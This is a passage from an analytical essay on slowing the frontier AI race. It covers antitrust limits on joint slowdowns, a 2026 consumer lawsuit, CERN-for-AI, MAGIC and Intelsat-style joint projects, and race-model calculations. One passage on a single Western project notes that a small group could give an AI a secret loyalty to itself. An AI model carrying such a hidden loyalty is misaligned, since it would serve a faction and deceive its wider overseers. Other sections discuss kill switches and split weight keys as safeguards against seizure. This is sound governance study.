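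Amodei also described a way to influence rivals without any agreement, which he calls the "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in adopting the practice. He admitted that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objected that Anthropic therefore draws others into the race for superintelligence as well as the race for safety. He doubts this is a good trade, since he considers Anthropic's safety standards far too low.

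### Two versions of one deal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade", but courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. They treat some agreements as illegal *per se*, without examining their effects. These include agreements to fix prices or divide up markets, and bare agreements to limit output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

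Suppose that two competing companies sign an agreement to train more slowly. They have agreed only to produce less, or produce it later, than they otherwise would, and they are not making anything together that would require this limit. A court would probably call the agreement a bare restriction on output and refuse to hear evidence about the dangers of AI. Holland & Knight think that no safety justification, however compelling, is likely to save such an agreement.

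Now suppose the companies instead agree to fund safety research together, while each decides when to train and release its own models. They are still competitors, but they are now producing something together, perhaps a better test for deception. A court would use the rule of reason. It might count cheaper tests and safer products as benefits, and fewer independent research teams as a harm. It would also ask whether the companies were using the project to tell each other their release dates. Felstead thinks most joint safety work would probably survive such a review, if anyone challenged it at all.

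Companies A and B cannot make an agreement to delay their models legal by calling it joint research. If they do fund research together but also privately agree to delay their models, the private agreement is still illegal.

A harder case is a deal to develop a test together and not release any model that fails it. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that antitrust lawyers disagree about such deals. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition. He also thought the law protects them as "ancillary" restraints, which are limits that support a legitimate joint activity. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thought the companies had put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down, because competition economists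 look first at whether an agreement reduces output. He thought they could have proposed joint safety protocols instead, with slower releases as a side effect.

A 1984 Supreme Court case about college football gives the companies some support. The Court applied the rule of reason to a restriction on output because teams cannot play each other without agreeing on some rules. But an AI company can build and sell a model without its rivals' cooperation, so the comparison is weak unless a court accepts that nobody could sell safe AI without an agreement.

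Even under the rule of reason, the companies could not defend their agreement just by arguing that competition in AI is dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that the rule of reason does not allow a defense that competition itself is unreasonable. A and B would have to show that their agreement improved competition, for example by helping customers compare the safety of different models.

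### Four ways to pause

Felstead applies these rules to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a danger test, and its rivals pause work on similar models. They resume only after investigating the danger and adding enough safeguards. The legal risk depends on what makes them pause:

| Why the companies pause | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
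| They have a contract with each other | High, because a court may find it illegal *per se* |
| Each has promised a shared auditor to pause if any company's model fails | Considerable, though they have some argument for the rule of reason |
| A law requires it | None under antitrust law |

The third row matters for Amodei's first step. Two companies can use the same embedded evaluators without agreeing to slow down. But if each promises the evaluators that it will pause whenever the other's model fails a test, the arrangement starts to work like a contract between the companies.

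Antitrust law therefore makes some races easier to escape than others. In an assurance game, company A can announce a delay and let its evaluators confirm it, and company B can then decide to delay too. Courts have held that rivals who merely watch and follow each other do not violate Section 1. In a prisoner's dilemma, A and B need something like a contract that penalises whichever releases early, which is the kind of contract a court is most likely to strike down.

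David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, argued that the companies don't need permission to slow down. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes him telling Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" because their two companies already set the pace. He added that they could be liable for enormous damages if their products enabled a serious cyberattack, and that customers prefer reliable models anyway. He is right that either company may legally slow down by itself, but one that does so risks losing customers to the other, a problem that antitrust law neither causes nor can fix. Sacks also wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", but such an agreement would expose them to an antitrust lawsuit.

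### The first lawsuit

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly. ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) says the alleged harm falls on people who pay for AI subscriptions. The plaintiffs want treble damages, which are three times the loss they can prove, and a court order to stop the alleged coordination.

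The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or minutes. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that they rely on public statements and press reports, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating.

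The public exchange is weak evidence of an agreement to slow down. Altman promised to let in evaluators, which he could do without the other companies' agreement, and Musk said that research would probably continue at the same speed. None of them named a rate of progress that the others accepted. The weeks of private work could be more damaging, depending on what the companies discussed. If they were comparing safety tests, the law mostly allows that.

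The lawsuit will discourage cooperation even if it fails, because companies now know that a customer may quote their public discussions of a slowdown in court. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the plaintiffs object to a private agreement that replaces each company's own responsibility with "collective restraint". They do not deny that AI should slow down for safety.

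### What the research law protects

Congress has already made it safer for competitors to do research together. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 covers joint ventures that analyse, experiment, develop techniques, test models or exchange research results. It gives them three kinds of protection:

- A court must use the rule of reason instead of finding the venture illegal *per se*.
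- If the partners have notified the government about the venture, they can limit any damages to the actual loss. A loss of $100 million would then cost them $100 million instead of $300 million.
- The partners may recover their legal fees if they win.

Two laboratories that signed a contract to design safety tests together would probably qualify for the rule-of-reason protection. Laboratories with only an informal understanding might not, because the protection applies to people "making or performing a contract".

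The Act does not cover agreements to restrict how the partners market, distribute or provide their products, or to divide up a market. It also excludes exchanging information about prices, costs or sales unless the research reasonably requires it. Felstead concludes that a joint pause in development may therefore fall outside the Act. A promise to train more slowly fits especially badly because it limits work, while the Act lists kinds of work that companies may do together.

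### Who could give permission

Felstead proposed several remedies in November 2025, before Amodei asked for a waiver. They differ in how much they would help with a slowdown:

| Remedy | Who must act | Effect on a joint slowdown | Can customers still sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add safety pauses to the 1993 Act | Congress | Courts weigh each one | Yes, but damages can be limited |
| Exempt the sharing of information about AI risks | Congress | Probably none | Not over the exempt sharing |
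| Issue new guidelines on cooperation | Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission | Could make official action less likely | Yes |
| Review one proposed deal in advance | Justice Department | Could make official action less likely | Yes |

The second remedy copies a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a version for AI that would exempt information and "assistance" intended to prevent or reduce a risk from frontier models. This would help a company warn its rivals about a dangerous flaw, but a promise to train less is hard to describe as information or assistance.

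The government had guidelines on cooperation between competitors until December 2024, when the agencies withdrew them. The guidelines would have been little use to the leading AI companies, because they offered "safety zones" only to partners with at most 20% of a market, or to research projects that faced at least three comparable independent efforts. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that the agencies asked for comments on new guidelines in February 2026 but had not issued any when it was written.

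Amodei's two suggestions could go further. If Congress passed a waiver that covered limits on training, the companies could make the first version of the deal, and customers could not sue over it. A promise by the Justice Department not to prosecute would be much less useful, since it would not have prevented the September lawsuit.

Mediation has a similar weakness. An official who chairs the companies' meetings can stop them from discussing prices and release dates, but the official's presence does not make an illegal agreement legal. In the *Socony-Vacuum* case of 1940, the Supreme Court held that oil companies gained no immunity even if government employees had known about their scheme and tacitly approved it. Mediation would work best if it led to a waiver or a binding rule.

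The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would ban superintelligence instead of letting companies decide the pace among themselves.

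A voluntary agreement to slow down would therefore also depend on the government. Under existing law, competing companies can mostly pool their safety research, and each can slow down on its own. But they need Congress's permission to bind each other to a slower pace, and Congress could instead require them to slow down. A requirement would need no waiver and would also cover companies that would have refused to sign an agreement.

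### What European law adds

The EU's competition rules ban agreements that restrict competition, but exempt some that improve products or promote technical progress, if customers get a fair share of the benefit. European regulators count a quicker launch among the benefits of joint research, so AI companies that wanted to launch more slowly would need to argue for an exemption on other grounds.

Companies that cooperate on legitimate research can end up making an illegal agreement. Clubic reports that several carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. Roger Alford, a law professor and former antitrust official, warned that AI companies could face a similar accusation in the United States if they agreed not to deploy safety measures. An agreement on minimum safety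 standards should therefore leave every member free to exceed them.

### Would the agreement be a cartel?

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, but suggest how to structure safety talks in the meantime. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only large, established companies could afford to comply with the rules Amodei wants, and that those rules would protect Anthropic from new companies and open-source models. It also questions whether the evaluators are independent. One of METR's funders is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

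AI Central points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when its competitors' models pass it. It gives the example of Project Glasswing, a group that Anthropic organised to find security flaws in critical infrastructure. Members got exclusive access to a model that Anthropic described as far more capable than any on public sale. There may be good security reasons for withholding such a model from the public, but the members also gain an advantage over everyone else.

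An agreement only to slow down would not hurt smaller developers in this way. If an open developer is six months behind the leaders and keeps working at its usual speed while the leaders halve theirs, then after a year the leaders have made six months' worth of progress and the open developer has made twelve. It has caught up, provided it did not depend on copying them. The leaders would save on training costs and might face less pressure to cut prices, which would hurt their customers.

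Smaller developers have more to fear from rules that also apply to them, such as compulsory tests, licences or thresholds that the leaders helped to write. But a slowdown that left them out would be less safe, because a careless one could overtake the careful companies. The leaders therefore have both selfish and safety reasons to want everyone included, and outsiders cannot tell which matters more to them just from a request to include everyone.

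Felstead would keep the exception for pauses narrow, letting companies pause together only in response to a specific danger, for a limited time, and through a transparent process that others can review. Under the Law Reform Institute's proposed exemption, the government could still go to court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Under Amodei's proposed legislation, companies that followed the new rules would still be liable for harm they caused, and states could set stricter rules. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want policies to target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and to avoid creating a regulator that could concentrate power in a few companies.

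These limits would make it harder to disguise a cartel as a safety agreement, but they do not specify who decides what counts as dangerous. If the leading companies decide, they can choose a test that their own models pass and an open model fails. A public body could give smaller developers a say, but it would probably depend on the leading companies for much of its technical knowledge.

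## One joint project in place of many

Companies that want to slow down together must first get permission to agree on a pace. A single joint project that replaced them all would not need permission, because there would be no other companies to coordinate with. It could stop training for six months to study a worrying model without being overtaken by a rival. In the 2013 race model, the risk of disaster is also usually lower when there are fewer teams.

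This assumes that the project has no rivals. If OpenAI and DeepSeek carry on as before, a new laboratory adds another competitor to the race. Proposals for a joint project, many of which go by the same name, differ greatly on what should happen to other developers.

### What a "CERN for AI" could be

The usual model for a joint project is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments run together. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found no consistent view of the form or purpose of a "CERN for AI", and distinguished five concepts. According to a comment, written with Claude's help, on the essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction: push for an IAEA instead*, the Simon Institute counted 14 proposals and three existing projects with the label. These include a public counterweight to commercial laboratories,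 an institute that tests models for safety, a supply of computing power for European companies, and a joint project to build frontier models.

A testing institute and a joint developer would have very different effects on a race. The institute might help everyone see how dangerous the models are. The joint developer would compete with existing developers unless it had a monopoly.

### A European laboratory among many

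The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published a detailed plan for a joint developer in *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025). The institution would study how AI models work, build large ones, apply them to social problems and develop hardware. At least a quarter of its spending on computing and staff would go to basic research, so that quick commercial projects could not crowd it out. It would cost an estimated €30–35 billion over three years, mostly for data centres.

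The founders would be EU and neighbouring countries, plus the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and see the most sensitive work, while partial members would pay less and see less. Petropoulos and colleagues recommend a Joint Undertaking, a form of public-private partnership under EU law, because the EU's supercomputing partnership was running ten months after it was proposed. A treaty takes longer, and the original CERN needed almost four and a half years from the first proposal to ratification, according to Seifert's *All sounds good except when you look*.

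The plan does not depend on other developers stopping. Petropoulos and colleagues want the institution to be able to advance the world's most capable systems one day, and to strengthen Europe's economy from the start. It would earn money by licensing its models, so if it succeeded, it would be another frontier developer that needs to keep its customers. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, makes a similar case for a partnership of "bridge powers", countries outside the two leading ones, which could sell reliable AI to industries that need to trust it. It cites CERN as a precedent, and also Airbus, which gave European countries a share of the aircraft industry by becoming a strong competitor to Boeing.

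A European laboratory that stayed two or three generations behind would leave the gap between the leader and the runner-up unchanged. If it caught up, it could narrow that gap, which in the 2013 race model makes the leader less careful. The laboratory would add more to the race as it got better at building frontier models, but it could still help in other ways, such as by showing customers that safer models are possible or reassuring its member states that they would have some access to AGI.

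The EU has moved slowly towards such a laboratory. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called for a CERN for AI in 2024. In February 2025 she announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. In November 2025 the Commission started RAISE, a pilot with about €107 million to pool computing power, data and researchers for using AI in science. The Commission also has a Frontier AI Initiative to support European models. These programmes are separate, and none of them stops anyone from training a model elsewhere.

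They are also small by the standards of the plan's supporters. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimated that Europe would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips to compete with the leading companies by 2026. The EU's ordinary "AI factories" could each spend at most €400 million on computing, enough for about 5,000 of these chips. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), in *Pooling Europe's compute*, suggested spreading a single training run over data centres in several countries, and recommended faster permits and grid connections. That might let Europe train a frontier model sooner, as they intend, but it is not a way to slow the race.

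An international centre could also study AI risks without trying to build the most capable models. Frazier, in *Prioritizing International AI Research*, argues that an international body is better suited to this research than a national or local one, and would prioritise it over international regulation. The centre's evidence might help convince a sceptical government that the danger is real. However, Chatham House, a British think tank, points out that such a centre would depend on companies for access to their best models. It would learn of problems late and could not restrain the developers it warned, and its researchers might see less than they would inside a frontier company.

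### What the original CERN shared

After the Second World War, no European country could afford the next generation of particle accelerators alone, so in 1954 twelve of them founded CERN to build the machines together and share them. According to Chatham House, each member state has one vote in CERN's council, whatever the state's size, and a simple majority decides.

CERN's member states had little reason to cheat each other. The organization's convention rules out work for military purposes and requires it to publish its results. A physicist who made a discovery six months before a colleague might win a Nobel Prize, but the physicist's country gained no market or weapon. In 1993, CERN gave away the technology of the World Wide Web, despite its enormous commercial value.

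CERN's members never promised to give up their own accelerators, and Britain, France and West Germany ran national machines alongside the shared ones. CERN also competed with the United States from the beginning. Its first big accelerator started up in November 1959, a few months before a slightly more powerful one at Brookhaven in New York. Brookhaven's physicists then made several of the most important discoveries of the next 15 years. CERN found the W and Z particles in 1983, which embarrassed American physicists and strengthened their case for a much larger machine in Texas. Congress cancelled that machine in 1993 after spending about $2 billion. Fermilab, near Chicago, was still searching for the Higgs boson in 2011, a year before CERN announced its discovery.

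Brookhaven and CERN helped each other while they competed. In 1952, Brookhaven's physicists worked out how to focus a particle beam with much smaller magnets and told visitors from CERN, which used the method in its own design. Such generosity is easier when only prestige is at stake. CERN shows that countries can share expensive equipment for decades, but it is weak evidence about whether they would share equipment that could give one of them power over the others. Competition continued even though CERN's equipment offered no such power.

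### MAGIC, a laboratory with a monopoly

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, wanted one laboratory to develop advanced AI and everyone else to stop. They proposed limiting outsiders' training runs to 10²⁴ (one trillion trillion) operations. Training DeepSeek-V3.2 took about four times as many, by Epoch AI's estimate. Companies could still build smaller, specialised systems, for example to read medical scans or detect fraud.

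Researchers in the consortium would start with systems about as capable as the best existing ones and try to redesign them to be provably safe. They would build something more capable only if they succeeded; otherwise, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. With a monopoly, MAGIC could accept a safer design that performed worse. Bostrom expected open release to take that option away from a careful leader.

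Laws would have to create the monopoly. Member countries would require cloud computing companies, which already track the size of their customers' training runs, to refuse any run above the limit. They would check each other's enforcement and keep a register of advanced chips. Countries that did not join could not buy the chips or the equipment to make them. *Taking control* (2023), which also recommends MAGIC, credits the global limit on computing power with keeping the consortium out of a race, so the shared laboratory would still need the limit.

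A fixed limit on computing power becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Kimi K2.5 apparently matched Grok 4 six months later with a hundredth of the computing power. If outsiders could keep improving at that rate, MAGIC would have to cut its limit a hundredfold in half a year to hold them at the same capability. Progress might be slower under a ban, because outsiders would have no frontier models to learn from. Hausenloy and colleagues expected to lower the limit over time, but each cut would bring more companies and researchers under the ban, and more of them would want to evade it.

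The consortium's research could also help those who evade the ban. If MAGIC found a way to get the same abilities from a smaller model, somebody could apply the method to a larger one and build a much more capable system. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore vet research before sharing it, even with member countries, and keep the facility off the internet. They would let any country join the ban and share the benefits, but admit fewer people to the most sensitive work. A share of the benefits might not satisfy a government that fears its rivals and cannot see what the laboratory is doing.

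They did not address whether governments would agree to any of this. They thought it plausible that the United States and a few other countries would first ban large training runs at home, then turn the bans into a treaty, and then found the consortium. Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) similarly combines a single facility for all frontier training with an agency to police it. Countries could build up large stocks of chips only if they had agreed to safe practices that the agency could verify.

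### An "Intelsat for AGI"

A more recent proposal is meant to make a monopoly acceptable to the country that would have to give up the most. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill models the project on Intelsat, the partnership that ran the first global satellite communications network. He tentatively thinks such a project is feasible and desirable, but expects many details of his proposal to be wrong.

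The nine founders would be the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the supply of chips. Other countries and large companies could buy in later. The founders would invite China to join, but not as a founder, because MacAskill assumes that the United States would not accept that. They would leave Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its chip factories, to make it easier for China to join.

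The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all the countries that follow the rules, and the remaining 23% would be sold in stages. Votes would depend on shares, but only countries could vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights and what values to give it, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders.

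The second condition could be all that stops the United States from passing a major decision alone. Suppose that shares owned by companies carry no votes, and that companies buy 22 of the 23 percentage points on sale. The United States would then have 52 of the remaining 78 votes, exactly two thirds, but would still need the consent of five other founders. The draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix omits that condition and requires only two thirds of the votes, so a government that signed the draft as written might get much less influence than he promises in his summary.

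Members would agree not to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations unless the project approved. They would also have to let inspectors check that the model was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. The compute limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's and twice Epoch AI's speculative estimate of Grok 4's training compute, so it would leave companies free to build models like those of 2025.

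Countries that did not join would face both rewards and penalties. To stay "in good standing", a country would have to stop its own frontier training and refrain from attacking members, including by cyberattack. In return it would get:

- cheap but restricted access to the project's models;
- the right to trade in AI and in products made with it;
- a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty;
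- a part of the 10% of shares, half of which the project would divide equally between countries and half by population.

A country that kept training would lose all AI-related trade with the members. The shares alone would not persuade a serious contender to stop. China has about 17% of the world's people, so if every country qualified, it would receive roughly 0.9% of the project for giving up its frontier models. China could buy more shares, but whether it accepted the offer would depend mainly on how much it feared exclusion from trade and trusted the promise about sovereignty.

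### Guarding against the largest member

Once the project had AGI, the United States could also take it over. As physical safeguards against this, MacAskill proposes putting half of the computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries, and giving the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches that shut the data centres down. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so nobody could unlock them without two thirds of the founders.

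Cryptographers can already split a key into nine parts so that any six, but no fewer, unlock a file. This would protect stored weights well, but a data centre normally has to decrypt a model to run it, so an American government could seize the running copies on its own territory. The switches are meant for that case. If any founder can use a switch alone, one frightened or hacked government can stop the whole project, but requiring several founders to act together gives a government that wants to take over more time to disconnect the switches.

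MacAskill would fund training runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to put the project far ahead of everybody else. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks it is worthwhile if the developers can then pause and resume work when they choose. The approach is worthwhile only if the lead lasts, because if outsiders keep up, perhaps by stealing the weights, the project will have shortened the time available for safety research without gaining the ability to pause.

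MacAskill gives several reasons why the United States might join. Its partners would share the costs, supply researchers and give it priority access to advanced chips, and it would give up little because it would keep a majority of the votes. The partners could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, sell that equipment to China, or close their markets to American AI. MacAskill admits that many of these threats look unlikely today, but he expects governments to behave differently if they believe that AGI could soon leave them powerless.

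These arguments are in tension. If American leaders expect AI to be about as important as electricity, the partners' money is useful but their threats are hard to believe. If they expect AI to improve itself explosively, the threats become more credible, but the reward for building it alone also grows. MacAskill thinks the project is more likely if American leaders expect explosive self-improvement, but that they probably won't expect it.

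### How Intelsat's monopoly ended

Intelsat began in 1964 on terms much like these. The United States had the rockets and the satellites. Comsat, a company that Congress had created, managed the system and started with 61% of the votes, but on important matters it needed the support of partners holding another 12.5%. The other countries accepted American control as an interim arrangement, and a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped any member's votes at 40%.

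MacAskill copies this sequence with an interim treaty, whose members would negotiate a permanent one within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat's other members had some bargaining power in their negotiations because the network was worth little without their telephone calls. But after AGI, the country with most of the votes and half the data centres might not need its partners for anything.

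Intelsat's rules against competition were weak. Under the permanent agreement, members who wanted a separate international satellite system had to consult Intelsat about whether the system would cause "significant economic harm", but Intelsat could only make recommendations. The economic test did not apply to domestic or military satellites. The Soviet Union stayed outside Intelsat and set up its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971.

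American control of rockets was more effective for a while. France and West Germany needed an American launch for their Symphonie communications satellites, and the United States agreed only on condition that the satellites did not compete commercially with Intelsat. They were launched in 1974 and 1975. The condition also strengthened the French argument that Europe needed its own rocket, and Ariane first flew in 1979. Export controls on AI chips could have the same effect, because they delay an outsider but also give it a reason to build its own chip industry.

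The United States eventually abandoned the monopoly it had set up. In 1984, President Reagan declared that separate international satellite systems were in the national interest. PanAmSat, a private American company, launched its first satellite in 1988, the same year the first fibre-optic cable crossed the Atlantic. In 2000, Congress passed a law to press Intelsat to privatise, which it did in 2001.

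Intelsat kept its privileged position for about twenty years, which would be ample for an AGI project that needed only a few years of calm. But a later American government could change its mind about AGI too, and license a private competitor at home. The partners could use kill switches to stop the joint project's data centres, but not the competitor's.

### Shares without a joint laboratory

Bostrom has proposed sharing AGI through an open global investment model, in which existing AI companies would build it and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. The companies' home governments would regulate them, but no government would have to pay for a laboratory, merge the companies or take them over. Bostrom also sees a safeguard in requiring both the company and its home government to agree before a project could go ahead, whereas a government that built AGI itself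 would need no one else's consent.

Racing could be reduced if the same investors owned competing companies. In the earlier example, suppose A's owners also hold shares in B, so A's managers value each unit of B's profit at w units of A's. If B tests, A gets 3 + 3w by testing and 4 + w by releasing early. If B releases early, A gets 1 + 4w by testing and 2 + 2w by releasing early. Testing is better for A in both cases if w is above one half. For that, A's typical owner would need to hold more than half as large a share of B as of A, and A's managers would have to take those holdings in B into account.

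Smaller holdings may do little to reduce racing. Google owns part of Anthropic, but the two still compete for the same customers. Under Bostrom's model, anyone may buy shares, but nobody has to hold a balanced mixture of them.

Foreign shareholders would also be less secure than voting members of a joint project might be. If an American company built AGI, a German pension fund that owned shares could receive some of the profits, but the American government could change the rules governing the company or block the payments. Shareholding might reduce a country's fear of missing out on wealth without much reducing its fear of domination.

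Some critics believe AGI development endangers everyone and find it unjust that founders and early investors would grow enormously rich from it. Bostrom answers that governments could tax such fortunes more heavily. Others worry that new investment would speed up development. Buying existing shares from other investors would give the company no money directly, but strong demand for its shares would make it easier to raise money later.

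### One project for the West

If China stays out, even an international monopoly will look much like a single Western project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines how such a project would affect racing, security and power.

Merging Western companies into one joint project would reduce racing between them, but the improvement might be modest. Teams inside the project could still compete for resources, and regulation could restrain separate companies without merging them. Competition also has some safety benefits, since rivals examine each other's models and publish safety research to look responsible.

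A joint American project could either reduce racing with China or increase it. Suppose that American companies would reach AGI in 24 months if they worked separately, and Chinese companies in 30. If pooling their chips brought the American date forward to 18 months, the lead would grow from six months to twelve, and the project could spend much of that time on safety. But China might respond by merging its own developers. If they then needed 22 months, the American lead would be only four months, and both countries would have less time before AGI than if neither had merged its developers.

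A merger might not speed up the Americans. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas, and China might try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan. Even with a long lead, American leaders might find it hard to pause a project they had justified as a way to beat China.

Security could also get better or worse. The government would probably protect one project more thoroughly than several, but the project would be a more valuable target. A large enough project might have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies had.

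The clearest drawback is the concentration of power. Forethought expects a single project to work closely with the US government and to face no Western competitor able to expose its misconduct. The project could keep its best systems to itself, because no rival would be selling something similar. A small group could also more easily give the AI a secret loyalty to themselves, since fewer outsiders would have the skill to find it. The project could spread access by licensing its models to many companies, but it could later withdraw the licences.

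Forethought's best guess in 2024 was that centralising Western development would probably do more harm than good, though it was very uncertain. MacAskill's 2026 proposal, from the same organisation, would keep the monopoly but have several countries watch each other. How far this avoids the harm of centralising depends on whether eight allies with 15% of the shares can restrain the ninth country. In some ways the allies would be less independent than competing companies are, because they would all own the same AI.

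### Who would stop the outsiders?

*A CERN for AI is a distraction: push for an IAEA instead* argues that a new European laboratory is politically realistic but would do little for safety, because it would be catching up with companies that had not stopped. Merging the leading companies and pausing everyone else would do a lot for safety but is probably unrealistic. The author would support that combination if it were on offer, but does not expect the companies' chief executives to give up control. The essay therefore recommends a treaty with limits that nobody may cross, followed by an agency to check compliance. This recommendation assumes that AI safety suffers mainly from a lack of enforcement and political will. A new laboratory would be more useful if the main problem were a lack of good safety research.

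Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, thinks people have dismissed the idea of a joint project too early. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley and a vision for a "CERN for AI"*, he argues that the biggest obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that addresses feasibility and the interests of companies and countries. His own plan has four steps. The members first build highly secure chips and data centres, because otherwise somebody would steal whatever they built next. Second, they pool their safety research and agree on how to proceed. Third, they develop AI well beyond human ability, and finally they share versions of it with the world.

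Brundage would let the project grow gradually. One company might contribute 1% of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%. Members could also make promises that take effect only when enough others have made them. For example, two companies could agree to test their models under a binding contract that applies only if both sign, so neither takes a risk by signing first. This addresses the fear of being the only careful company, but it doesn't bring in a company that prefers to stay out. Brundage also suspects that the members would need an exemption from antitrust law.

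Brundage relies mostly on a long lead to deal with outsiders. The project would have more chips and researchers than anyone else, and it would divide its technical secrets between teams so that one leak could not give everything away. A small competitor would then fail to catch up even if it ignored safety completely. This could work against a start-up, but Brundage admits that it is less convincing against China, and he thinks the project would soon have to face the question of Chinese membership. A lead also fails to protect against outsiders if some fixed level of capability is dangerous whoever is ahead. For example, a group might be able to design a biological weapon with an AI that is not the best in the world.

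More detailed plans have appeared since Brundage wrote, and the details matter, as the voting rules in MacAskill's draft show. But they cannot make outsiders stop. The proposals deal with outsiders in these ways:

| Proposal | May outsiders train frontier models? | What would stop them? |
|---|---|---|
| European laboratory (Petropoulos and colleagues) | Yes | Nothing in the project itself |
| Open global investment (Bostrom) | Yes | Only their own government's rules |
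| Gradual merger (Brundage) | Yes, at first | The project's lead, and possibly later laws |
| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | Not above 10²⁷ operations without approval, if they want its benefits | Loss of AI-related trade |
| Single facility (Future of Life Institute) | No | Limits on chip imports |
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | No | National bans and chip export controls |

The last three proposals would do the most to reduce racing, and all three depend on law or economic pressure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise proposes combining an American-led partnership of allies with domestic regulation, an inspection agency and a treaty against the spread of frontier AI. According to the paper, frontier AI is easier to govern because training it requires huge, expensive and visible infrastructure.

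Without the ban, MAGIC would be a slow and careful laboratory that its competitors could soon overtake. The ban alone would stop everyone who obeyed it from racing above the limit, but the laboratory gives countries a reason to obey. A country that gives up its own frontier models may accept the loss more easily, and have less reason to train in secret, if it gets a share of the joint project's medicines, profits and decisions.

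## What binding rules do to the race

MAGIC and similar proposals need laws that stop outsiders from training frontier models. A government can also make rules for developers without building its own laboratory. If it sets a safety floor, or required minimum of safety work, a developer that obeys it can gain only a little speed by cutting safety, and knows that its rivals have to obey it too.

### A safety floor in the race model

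The 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues gives an idea of how much a binding rule could matter. Their model has no regulator, so the calculations here extend it and are not results from their paper. The calculations assume that everyone knows everyone's capability, that enmity is 1, and that a rule requires safety of at least 0.9.

Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.8 and the runner-up 0.5, and each team's score is its capability minus its safety. Without a rule, the leader can raise its safety only to 0.3, the size of its lead, without falling behind a runner-up that takes no precautions, so the risk of disaster is 70%. If a rule requires both teams to have a safety of at least 0.9, the runner-up can score at most −0.4. The leader scores −0.2 even with complete safety, so it takes every precaution and still wins.

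If the rule binds only the leader, the leader can score at most 0.8 − 0.9, or −0.1. The runner-up beats that with any safety below 0.6. It therefore wins with a safety just under 0.6, and the risk is just over 40%. The same steps with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give the second row:

| Capabilities | No rule | Rule binds both | Rule binds only the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.5 | Leader wins, 70% risk | Leader wins, no risk | Runner-up wins, just over 40% risk |
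| 0.9 and 0.4 | Leader wins, 50% risk | Leader wins, no risk | Runner-up wins, just over 60% risk |

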